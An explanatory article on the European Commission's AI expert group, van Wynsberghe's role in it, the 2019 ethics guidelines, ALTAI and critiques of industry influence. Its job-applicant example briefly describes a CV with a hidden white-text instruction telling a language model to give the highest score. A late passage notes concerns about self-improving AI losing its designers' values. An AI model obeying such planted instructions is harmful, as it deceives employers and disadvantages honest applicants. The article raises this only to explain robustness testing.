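# Aimee van Wynsberghe and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI

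## What was the expert group, and what was van Wynsberghe's part in it?

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to advise it on AI. The group's 52 members came from universities, companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups, and over two years they wrote four documents. The best known is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019, a voluntary framework. It preceded the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and which has been in force since August 2024. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher who works on the ethics of robots and AI, was one of the members. The group published its texts collectively, so it is hard to establish what she contributed to them.

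### Why the Commission wanted a group, and whom it chose

In October 2017 the heads of the EU's national governments asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which aimed to increase investment in AI, prepare for its social and economic effects, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework. The expert group was to help carry this out. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Nathalie Smuha (2019) adds a more practical motive. Denmark, Finland, Germany, the UK and several international bodies had all begun their own work on AI or data ethics, and a company selling across the single market could not know which set of principles to follow. The Commission wanted one European text that was more concrete than the existing lists of principles.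 Smuha is the best-informed witness to the group's procedure because she coordinated it from inside the Commission, but that role also means her account, though written in her own name, is hardly detached.

The European Commission began recruiting members for the group before it published the strategy. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* opened on 9 March 2018 and closed a month later. Under the call, the group was to propose ethics guidelines, recommend policy on the medium- and long-term challenges of AI, and steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. The group's output would not bind the Commission.

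People could apply as individuals or to represent an interest shared by several organisations. Organisations could also apply in their own right and send a representative. Individuals had to declare their interests and promise to act independently and in the public interest. The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, selected the members. It looked for good English and competence in AI or a related field, such as law, ethics, philosophy, consumer protection or labour economics, and sought a balance of gender, age and origin among those appointed as individuals. Members of parliaments could not apply. Appointments were for two years and unpaid, apart from travel and subsistence expenses.

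The call had set a limit of 30 members. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and named 52 people on 14 June 2018, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group had 30 men and 22 women, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, and their employers included Google, IBM, Bosch, SAP and Bayer.

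The figure of 52 members remained in use even though the group's membership changed. The German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, an institutional member at the start, was no longer a member by October 2018. Two months later, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) still referred to "the 52 of us" above a list of 51 names. Judging by the affiliations listed, about 23 of the 51 came from business, mostly from companies but also from five trade associations, two investors and a consultancy. About 18 came from universities and research institutes. Seven represented consumers, workers, disabled people, digital rights or similar causes, and three had ties to public bodies or a government. These numbers are approximate because a few people fit more than one category, but business clearly had a large share of the members, which critics later emphasized.

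Philosophers were a small minority of the group. *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, named five: Mark Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi, Eric Hilgendorf, Thomas Metzinger and van Wynsberghe. The site's editor added van Wynsberghe after a reader asked about the criteria for the list.

### Two years of work

The plan in the call was to have draft guidelines by the summer of 2018, which was unrealistic because the group first met in late June. The draft was instead due at the end of the year and the final text in March 2019. Nine months is not unusual for a Commission expert group, but Smuha points out that this one had two reports to write, and that a group on digital change in labour markets with the same nine months had only nine members. Some of the complaints about the timetable came from the group's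 own members.

The group met five times before its draft guidelines appeared on 18 December 2018. In the six-week public consultation that followed, more than 500 commenters responded through an online form, and representatives of the member states gave their views on 22 January 2019. The group met four more times to produce the final text, handed it to the Commission in March and published it on 8 April 2019. The same day, the Commission issued a formal communication that welcomed the guidelines and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. Smuha notes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and that few of their reports ever become the subject of a communication. Even with this endorsement, the guidelines were not a Commission document and remained legally non-binding.

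The guidelines end with an assessment list, a set of questions an organisation can use to check its own AI system. The list was still unfinished when the guidelines were published. The members had meant to try it on a few real cases first but ran out of time. They were reluctant to release it untested, so they proposed a trial period after publication, and the Commission agreed.

That piloting phase began on 26 June 2019 at the first assembly of the AI Alliance, where the group also presented its second report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI. This report is addressed to the EU's institutions and member states, whereas the guidelines are for those who build, deploy and use AI. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, according to the Commission's page about the group.

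Organisations could give feedback on the assessment list through a survey, in interviews or on the Alliance's forum until 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The group presented the revised list, renamed ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Its mandate ended six days later with its last document, a paper on how the policy recommendations might apply to healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association represented in the group, announced the paper in *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020).

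### How the group drafted, and what a member's name on the text means

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman, chaired the group, with the computer scientists Nozha Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan as vice-chairs. Commission staff helped prepare the texts. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces the group's official register entry, which lists no formal subgroups, but the members did divide the work. For example, after commenters objected that the draft guidelines blurred the line between law and ethics, a small "legal task force" of members went through the text to separate the two.

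The call also provided for rapporteurs. In EU usage, a rapporteur is the member of a body who prepares a text on the others' behalf and reports back to them. In the expert group, this was an occasional duty that any member might be given, not a standing office. At least for the policy recommendations, rapporteurs were assigned by chapter. In a June 2019 statement, for example, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) described its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, as co-rapporteur for the chapter on governance and regulation.

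The group was to decide by consensus. If that failed, it could vote by simple majority, and anyone who voted against or abstained could attach a statement of their reasons. Smuha thinks the consensus rule prevented any single camp from imposing its opinion on the rest. She adds that on the most disputed points, members often did not split by industry, academia and civil society. One of those points was whether the guidelines should list two speculative technologies among their concerns: artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can, and artificial moral agents, systems that make their own moral judgments and act on them. The members were still arguing about this in the last hour of the last meeting. Sabine Köszegi, a labour scientist at TU Wien who sat on the group, described its discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

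Even so, all 52 members signed the guidelines and none used the right to dissent. But the group had issued the December draft "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points". The final version opens with a similar caution, which Smuha paraphrases as saying that the consensus covers the document as a whole and that not every member necessarily agrees with every statement. A member's signature therefore shows that they backed the framework and chose not to object in public, but not which passages they wrote or would have preferred to remove.

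### Van Wynsberghe's part

In 2018 van Wynsberghe was an assistant professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft in the Netherlands, known more for her work on robots than on AI in general. According to the World Economic Forum's *Aimee van Wynsberghe*, she began her career working with surgical robots at a research centre in Canada. Her first degree was in cell biology, followed by master's degrees in applied ethics and bioethics. In 2012 she received her doctorate from the University of Twente with a thesis on an ethical framework for designing care robots, which help look after patients and the elderly. She also wrote the book *Healthcare Robots: Ethics, Design, and Implementation*. In 2015 she co-founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics and is its president. These dates come from her CV in the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe* (2023), which also shows that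 from 2019, while the expert group was still at work, she held two positions at the consultancy Deloitte, one as an expert on digital ethics. In 2021 she moved to Bonn as Alexander von Humboldt Professor for Applied Ethics of AI and director of the university's Institute for Science and Ethics.

Van Wynsberghe was a member of the expert group. TU Delft announced her appointment on 26 June 2018 in *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018), and the member list in the December draft includes her, with TU Delft beside her name.

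Her title is less certain. The Bonn CV lists her as "Rapporteur, European Commission High-Level Expert Group on AI" from 2018 to 2020. The member list in the December draft marks the chair and two vice-chairs but no rapporteurs, so van Wynsberghe appears there as an ordinary member. This is weak evidence against the CV, because the group did have rapporteurs, as Bonefeld-Dahl's case shows, and a member list would probably omit the role if it was a temporary duty attached to one chapter or report. But the CV entry names no chapter or report, and its dates cover the group's whole life, which fits poorly with a task the Commission had described as ad hoc. The cautious reading is that she was a member throughout and, by her own account, a rapporteur.

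There is also little record of her work around the group. In *ALLAI officially launched at WorldSummit AI*, Catelijne Muller reported that she and the other two Dutch members, van Wynsberghe and Virginia Dignum, had founded ALLAI Netherlands, an alliance meant to bring companies, unions, researchers and others into the debate on responsible AI. When the policy recommendations appeared, the alliance wrote in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* that its three founders were proud to have contributed. That sentence names Muller twice and omits van Wynsberghe, which is surely a mistake, since it mentions three founders. It gives no details of what any of them contributed.

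Van Wynsberghe joined the group in June 2018, and it ceased to exist in July 2020, but some biographies also overstate how long she served. The World Economic Forum's biography still described her as a current member on a page with a 2024 copyright line. It also placed her at Delft, which she had left in 2021, so the text was out of date.

Smuha does not say who took which side in the group's arguments. In 2019, van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins published "Critiquing the Reasons for Artificial Moral Agents", on one of the two subjects the group argued about until its final hour, so she very probably had a view when it came up. The paper is evidence of what she thought, but it doesn't show what she said in the room or whose wording prevailed.

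## What do the ethics guidelines and the policy recommendations say?

The guidelines have three chapters, which go from the abstract to the concrete. The first sets out four ethical principles, the second seven requirements, and the third a list of questions for checking a particular system. Smuha writes that the members did not want another set of principles that companies could endorse as an "empty PR-exercise". So they tried to work out what a developer should do to respect human autonomy, for example, or to be transparent. They called their intended readers "AI practitioners", a term that leaves out end-users and consumers.

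### Three components and four principles

The group defines trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws and regulations. Ethical AI also respects ethical principles and values, which matters where the law is out of date or has a gap. Robust AI is reliable both technically and socially. The group requires this because a system can do harm even if everyone involved means well.

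The rest of the guidelines covers only the second and third components. For the first, the group points to law that already applied to AI in 2019, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's directives against discrimination, and assumes that practitioners will obey it. This was sensible, because the group had no power to make law or interpret it authoritatively, and Smuha describes its guidance as additional to any legal obligations. Whether existing law was good enough was a question for legislators, so it belonged in the policy recommendations. But a company can follow the guidelines closely and still break the law, and the group warns that completing the assessment list is not evidence of legal compliance.

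The four principles come from the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in international human rights law. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should leave people able to make their own decisions and should not deceive or manipulate them. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm and extends to the natural environment and other living beings. Substantive fairness means distributing benefits and burdens justly and without unfair bias, and procedural fairness means that people can contest a decision and obtain redress.

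The last principle, explicability, means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, how it reached a decision that affects them. For "black box" systems, whose results even their developers cannot fully explain, the group recommends other measures, such as keeping records and allowing audits. How much an organisation should explain depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong result would be.

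These principles can conflict. The group's example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. It may prevent harm, but it can also involve surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy. The group states that there is "no fixed solution" and does not rank the principles or give a formula for weighing them. It recommends that practitioners identify the interests at stake, reason from evidence rather than intuition, document the trade-off they choose, and keep reviewing it.

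The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI set two limits on trade-offs. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so nobody may trade them off against a benefit. And if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. These limits are strict as written, but their weakness is that the organisation that wants to deploy the system also judges whether a trade-off is acceptable.

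### The seven requirements

From the principles the group derives seven requirements, which it considers equally important and which apply throughout a system's life. In substance, going by the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and the sub-headings that Smuha lists, they are:

1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions and to oversee the system, which should support their fundamental rights.
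2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should withstand attack, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation should protect privacy, check the quality and integrity of its data, and control who has access to them.
4. Transparency: the organisation should be able to trace and explain the system's decisions, and should tell people that they are dealing with AI and what it can and cannot do.
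5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the organisation should avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to disabled people, and involve those whom it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation should consider what the system does to society, democracy, other living beings and the environment, with future generations in mind.
7. Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people whom it harms should have accessible redress.

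The sixth requirement is the broadest. In one part, the group worried that constant contact with AI that imitates social interaction could change people's relationships and attachments and weaken their social skills. Another part concerns institutions and democracy, including elections.

The group asks organisations to develop, deploy and use AI in the most environmentally friendly way possible, and to consider the whole supply chain as well as the system itself. Its most concrete suggestion is to examine the resources and energy that training consumes and choose less harmful options.

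The guidelines set no limit in kilowatt-hours or tonnes of carbon, no baseline for judging whether an option is less harmful, and no point at which a system uses too much energy to be trustworthy. They also don't require organisations to measure a system's environmental impact. The closest they come is a question in the assessment list about whether the organisation has set up a way to do so, and an organisation can answer no. One that doesn't measure will often be unable to tell which option is less harmful, so the request to choose that option has little force. The Commission's summary uses the word "must" about sustainability, but the guidelines are voluntary.

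### From the 2019 assessment list to ALTAI

The questions in the third chapter are a draft that organisations tested in 2019. According to DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*, the trial included fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and two public questionnaires, for technical and non-technical stakeholders. The group then produced ALTAI, which the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) describes as a set of concrete steps for developers and deployers. ALTAI is available as a document and a web tool.

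The seven requirements stayed the same, but some of the questions changed. In 2019 the group had asked, under human agency, whether the organisation had assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights. In ALTAI this assessment became a step to complete before starting on the list. The group also moved the question about people's attachment to AI from the sixth requirement to the first, and gave the effects on work and skills their own heading under the sixth.

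The environmental question became more specific. The 2019 version gave the type of energy used by data centres as an example of what to measure, whereas ALTAI gives the amount of energy used and the carbon emissions. This is an improvement, since a data centre can run on renewable power and still use a lot of it. But the group also added "where possible" and still set no threshold.

### An example: ranking job applicants

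Suppose a company buys access to a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, and adapts it to rank job applicants by scoring their CVs. Recruiters then interview the people at the top. The company did not build the model, but the AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) is for systems that an organisation procures or uses as well as those it develops. The list's questions have no pass mark, so "failure" here means an answer showing that the company has not done what a question is about.

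For the first requirement, the company has to describe its human oversight. The group distinguishes three kinds. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. With a human in command, people oversee the system's wider effects and decide whether and when to use it. Other questions are about training for the overseers and the risk that staff will rely on the system too much. If 800 people apply and the recruiters open only the top 20 CVs, nobody reviews the other 780, so the company would fail the requirement even if it calls this a human in the loop.

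Technical robustness includes accuracy, reproducibility and resistance to attacks. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a CV for the model to award the highest score. The same CV might score 81 on Monday and 64 on Tuesday. A company fails this requirement if it has never tested for either problem, or if it has no other way to process applications when it has to switch the tool off.

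The privacy questions about the personal data in the CVs include whether the company has carried out a data protection impact assessment and whether it collects more data than it needs. The company would clearly fail on privacy if it trained the tool on ten years of old applications without checking what the applicants had been told about the use of their data.

Transparency is harder to achieve. The company should be able to trace which data and which version of the model produced a ranking, explain the result, and tell applicants about the tool's purpose and limitations. But a language model can produce a fluent reason for a low score that has little to do with how it arrived at it. If the company passes that reason on to applicants without checking it, it has not explained the decision.

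Under the fifth requirement, the company needs a strategy against bias, a definition of fairness and a way to measure whether the tool meets it. Removing names from the CVs is not enough, because schools, hobbies and career gaps can also reveal someone's ethnicity or sex. The list also includes a question about involving the widest possible range of stakeholders in the design, and a company that consulted only its own recruiters would do badly on it.

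The sixth requirement is the easiest to pass. The company should inform and consult the recruiters whose work will change, and it clearly fails if it has not. But it is hard to say what would count as failing on energy. The supplier trained the original model, probably using far more energy than the company needs to adapt it, and the group gives no rule for dividing that energy use between a supplier and its customers. The company could count only its own use, or reply that measurement was not possible.

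Finally, accountability depends on whether independent auditors could examine the tool, whether the company has documented its trade-offs, and whether a rejected applicant can challenge the result. The company would fail on accountability if it sent rejections from a no-reply address and offered no other way to appeal.

If the company fails on all seven requirements, it faces no consequences under ALTAI. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that ALTAI is not mandatory, that it had no certification scheme, and that organisations may add or ignore elements as they see fit, so the company could drop the questions it failed. It does not have to publish its answers, show them to anyone or postpone the launch. ALTAI is therefore useful mainly to a company that already wants to find its own mistakes. A rejected applicant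 might still have a claim under discrimination or data protection law, but that claim would not depend on ALTAI.

### The policy recommendations

The group addressed its second report to institutions that can impose consequences for failure. Smart Cities Dive credited the report to the Commission, but the European Commission's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes it to the group.

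The AI HLEG made 33 recommendations. ALLAI counted more than 100, presumably because it included the separate points under each one. The first half of the report covers four areas where AI should have a positive impact: humans and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research. The second half covers what Europe needs to achieve that impact: data and infrastructure, skills, governance and regulation, and investment.

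Many of the policy recommendations are economic. Smuha mentions a recommendation to create a single European market for trustworthy AI, and the group wanted public bodies to use their purchasing power to support it. Other proposals are closer to the guidelines. Smart Cities Dive lists auditing mechanisms for AI systems, possible certification, tools to detect bias in government decisions, and a recommendation not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. The group also proposed what JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) calls "mandatory self-identification", which would require whoever deploys an AI system to disclose that it is not human. The guidelines included this disclosure as a voluntary part of transparency.

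The group recommended a risk-based approach to regulation. The more serious or likely the harm from a kind of AI, whether to individuals or to society, the stronger the legal response should be. For unacceptable or especially serious risks, legislators should follow the precautionary principle, which means acting before the harm is certain. But the group also wanted them to check existing laws for gaps before writing new ones, and to avoid unnecessarily prescriptive rules. Under this approach, a spam filter would presumably need few or no new rules, while the hiring tool, which can keep people from getting a job, would need more.

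The group was firmest about mass scoring, the use of AI to rate individuals on a large scale. The guidelines did not include the red lines that some members wanted, and they listed the scoring of citizens only as a concern. Less than three months later, the group called for a ban in its policy recommendations. The change of audience may partly explain this, since legislators can enact a ban but the guidelines were voluntary. ALLAI put the ban first in its list of the most eye-catching recommendations.

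The language on surveillance is weaker. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group's warning that governments may be tempted to "secure society" with a pervasive AI surveillance system, which would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". The group asked governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, and wanted clear, strict rules for surveillance in the name of national security. This would still allow surveillance that a government considers proportionate. The group also recommended countering commercial surveillance.

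The Commission lists sustainability first among the aims of the recommendations, ahead of growth, competitiveness and inclusion. But the word can mean two things. Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group publishes AI policy and investment recommendations* refers to AI that can "ensure sustainability", which makes AI a means to an environmental end. VentureBeat writes of "sustainable AI systems", which suggests that the systems themselves should do less damage. The group did say that policymakers should protect the environment, along with people and society. But a government could act on the first meaning, for instance by funding AI for climate research, without considering how much energy the AI uses.

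## What did critics and defenders say about the guidelines?

The best-known critic of the guidelines, Thomas Metzinger, helped write them. He is a philosopher at the University of Mainz and represented the European University Association in the group. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, he published an op-ed in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* calling them lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. In the excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he also described the text as a compromise he was not proud of, but still "the best in the world on the subject", and said the United States and China had nothing comparable. In a 2021 interview with *Forschung & Lehre*, a German magazine about universities, he still thought the basic European idea was exactly right, but said the group could have written something much better.

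There is no known public statement by van Wynsberghe on these disputes.

### The red lines

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out entirely. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two men organised several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

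*EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a leaked internal draft with a section on "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, replaced it with a section on "critical concerns". In that section, the members admitted that they had not agreed how far these uses were a concern, and they asked the public for its views.

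The published draft also gave reasons for allowing some of the uses. Automatic identification could help detect fraud or terrorist financing. Schools and driving-licence authorities already scored people in limited ways. Autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage, although the group supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position on them. One outright prohibition remained in an earlier part of the draft, which said that governments should never systematically score their citizens.

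Metzinger blames industry for the change. In *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), he told EUobserver that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to take it out. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared.

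Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this in 2019 and did not reply to EUobserver's questions in 2022. Microsoft, a member of DIGITALEUROPE, strongly endorsed the final guidelines. Kutterer's response for the company, *Guidelines released for ethical and trustworthy AI*, does not mention red lines but repeats Microsoft's call for governments to regulate facial recognition, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. The leaked draft confirms that the wording changed, and two members say industry pushed for the change. The evidence for the ultimatum is Metzinger's account, and no industry representative has publicly given another version.

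Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the expert group and co-founder of the Danish organisation DataEthics, defended the softer text. Like Metzinger, she believed that Europe had to draw a line in several areas. But in *A human centric approach to AI*, she argued that mass scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation with an unequivocal message, which ethics guidelines could not provide. She expected the group to return to the subject in its policy recommendations, which did call for a ban on mass scoring in June 2019. EUobserver therefore exaggerates when it writes that red lines "disappeared from the agenda".

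Her defence has limits. The group's later recommendations on surveillance fell short of a ban. A voluntary text can also state that a practice is wrong, so the guidelines could have included an instruction to developers never to build a system for scoring citizens, just as they include one to keep records. The digital rights group Access Now, also a member of the expert group, was not satisfied either, and in *Algorithmic accountability* it urged the Commission to set out Europe's red lines.

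Metzinger overstates his case when he says the guidelines contain no non-negotiable principles, because the guidelines treat human dignity as absolute. But they no longer say which uses of AI would violate it, and that guidance would have been the easiest part for developers to apply.

### How much weight industry had

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including lobbying associations, but only four ethics experts and ten organisations for consumer protection and civil rights. EUobserver also counted 26 business members, but out of 56, along with 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations. The higher total may include people who joined as replacements. Business had 50% of the seats by the first count and 46% by the second. The counts of civil society members differ more because they depend on which organisations belong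 in that category.

Some companies were represented in the group more than once. Pachl pointed out that SAP had its own AI expert in the group, DIGITALEUROPE lobbied for it there, and the chair, Ala-Pietilä, sat on its supervisory board. She also noted that the group had no academic specialist in data protection. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave up its own. According to internal documents that EUobserver saw, the Commission had originally planned to include more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

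EUobserver then searched public information for funding ties among the members who did not represent business. It found that at least nine worked at institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, including TU Delft, where van Wynsberghe worked at the time. The count is based on where members worked, so it does not show that any company paid them or influenced their work.

In two cases the connection was closer. Luciano Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a chair at the College of Europe that Google funded. Both denied a conflict of interest. Floridi said he worked with full academic freedom, and Renda said Google had played no part in his selection. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check what anyone had declared.

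Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, suggested to EUobserver that funding from large technology companies can make favourable views over-represented without changing anyone's mind, because academics who are critical of those companies are less likely to apply for posts they fund. This is plausible, but funding is a poor guide to what a particular member of the group wanted. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, yet it campaigned for red lines and criticised industry's dominance of the group.

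There is a good practical case for including companies, because they build most of the systems and guidelines without legal force have an effect only if companies choose to follow them. Kutterer called the assessment list a welcome addition to Microsoft's toolbox and said the company looked forward to joining the pilot. Bonefeld-Dahl defended the group as "very diverse". Hasselbalch thought public accounts of a clash between industry and civil society were too simple, because each camp had competing interests within it. Bergmann's work on the red lines is an example.

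The companies did not always get their way. When Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused. The group also decided not to write its drafts in Google Docs.

Still, companies' expertise is more relevant to some questions than others. An engineer who has tested hiring software knows which checks are feasible, but a company that sells facial recognition has no special insight into whether police should use it on a crowd, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Even with fewer seats, companies could have contributed their technical knowledge through the public consultation and the pilot.

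The same complaint has since come up about the committee that drafts European technical standards for AI. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that only 9% of the committee's members came from civil society organisations. The share in the expert group was about 11%, according to EUobserver's figures.

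### Can AI be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the group's central term, "trustworthy AI", which he called "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, explains the philosophy behind this objection, which distinguishes trust from reliance. People rely on a shelf to hold their books and may be annoyed if it collapses, but the shelf has not betrayed them in the way a friend does by breaking a promise.

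On this view, a party can be trusted only if it could also betray that trust. It must have goodwill, or at least understand that others are counting on it and treat this as a reason to act. An AI system has no goodwill and cannot commit itself to anything, so people can rely on it but not trust it, and calling it trustworthy is a category mistake.

Defining trust as a calculation that something will probably work would avoid this conclusion, but the philosopher Mark Ryan argues that this is only reliance, and he would prefer the group to talk about "reliable AI". Freiman thinks the choice of word has practical consequences. If people treat a system as trustworthy, they may also hold it responsible when something goes wrong, although it cannot apologise or pay compensation, and the company that built it may escape blame.

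Defenders usually reply that "trustworthy AI" refers to the people and institutions around a system, just as someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting the engineers who built it and the people who maintain it. Ryan himself reads the expert group as saying that the people and organisations behind AI can also deserve trust. Other philosophers reject the premise that only people can be trusted. Matthias Braun and his co-authors point out that we also speak of trusting guide dogs, prostheses and institutions.

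The reply about people and institutions fits the guidelines well, since many of their requirements, such as providing redress and answering for results, are for organisations and cannot be met by software. But the reply also means that nobody can certify a product as permanently trustworthy. If a well-tested surveillance system passes from an honest operator to a corrupt one, people lose their reason to trust it even though the code is the same. Metzinger makes the related point that good, robust AI helps an untrustworthy government or company behave unethically more effectively.

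He does not reject the aim behind the term. In 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed the Commission's plans in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They repeated the conceptual objection but called the continuing emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

### Ethics washing and the value of voluntary principles

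Metzinger's most serious charge was ethics washing. He told Klöver and Fanta that companies take part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent legislation, and that politicians also sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation. The term was already in use, but in *Digital ethicswashing*, Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024) write that ethics washing has become an issue particularly since his criticism.

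The suspicion is much older than AI ethics. In 1991, the Commission set up a group of advisers on the ethics of biotechnology. A year later, a Green member of the European Parliament wrote that many campaigners saw the group as a "tranquilizer pill for public opinion" (Casiraghi, 2023).

Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. This suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter rules. Industry benefited from the delay of some months, but the evidence does not show that industry planned it. The deadline is enough to explain the interruption, and the group still published its policy recommendations in June 2019.

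Floridi answered the charge of weakness in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, published a month after the guidelines appeared. He agreed that AI needs law as well as ethics, but argued that ethics can guide new legislation and go further than the law. For example, there may be ethical reasons not to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, even where this is legal. He conceded that the guidelines were not very original. More than 70 sets of AI principles already existed, and he feared that companies would shop around for whichever one justified what they were already doing. He therefore thought the EU needed one authoritative benchmark.

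His article disclosed that Google had funded some of his research. The argument for a common benchmark is sound, but it does not answer the main objection. Pachl and Metzinger saw some use in ethics, but they wanted binding rules, and a benchmark that a company can ignore does not replace them.

Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the group after Smuha, examined what makes a set of principles usable in government policy. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) identified three helpful features in how the group worked. Its members came from many fields. It collected public feedback both on the draft and after publication, whereas most such groups ask for comments only before they start writing, if at all. It also supplied what Stix calls toolboxes, with technical methods such as testing and validation and non-technical ones such as certification, regulation and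 more diverse hiring.

She recommended a review of the technology, existing law and public understanding before future groups begin drafting. She also accepted some of the criticism of the membership, writing that the balance between industry and civil society could have been better. She added that the Commission could select under-represented organisations directly, such as the European Network Against Racism.

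Stix's main evidence that the guidelines mattered is the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which set out plans for legislation and used the seven requirements as the basis for legal obligations on high-risk systems. Few other sets of principles have had a comparable effect. It is less clear whether the group's working methods produced it. The Commission had appointed the group and asked for the guidelines, so it might have used them however the members had worked. Stix's analysis also concerns policy, and does not show that companies changed their systems.

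The group's own members disagreed about the White Paper. The European Commission describes it as "largely inspired" by the group's work. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh welcomed its proposal to assess high-risk systems before they go on sale, but complained that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. The Commission had left out autonomous weapons and a recommendation for 720 professorships in AI ethics. It had also not waited for the group's final results, and members learned of the paper from the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

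These accounts are compatible, because the Commission could borrow the general framework without consulting the people who wrote it. EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the seven requirements in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and that it dismissed environmental and social well-being in a footnote as "too vague for a legal act".

### The missing long-term risks

The December draft had a section on longer-term concerns, such as AI that has subjective experiences, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group thought these might be very unlikely but could do great harm. According to the footnotes, conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, moral agents could make it harder to keep humans responsible, and a self-improving system might lose the human values its designers had carefully built in. The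 group asked only that people keep such possibilities in mind and invest in reducing the uncertainty, but it still described the section as "highly controversial".

The final text still contains a short general passage on long-term concerns, with the examples in a footnote. According to the text, some members considered these examples possible long-term risks, while many others found this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document.

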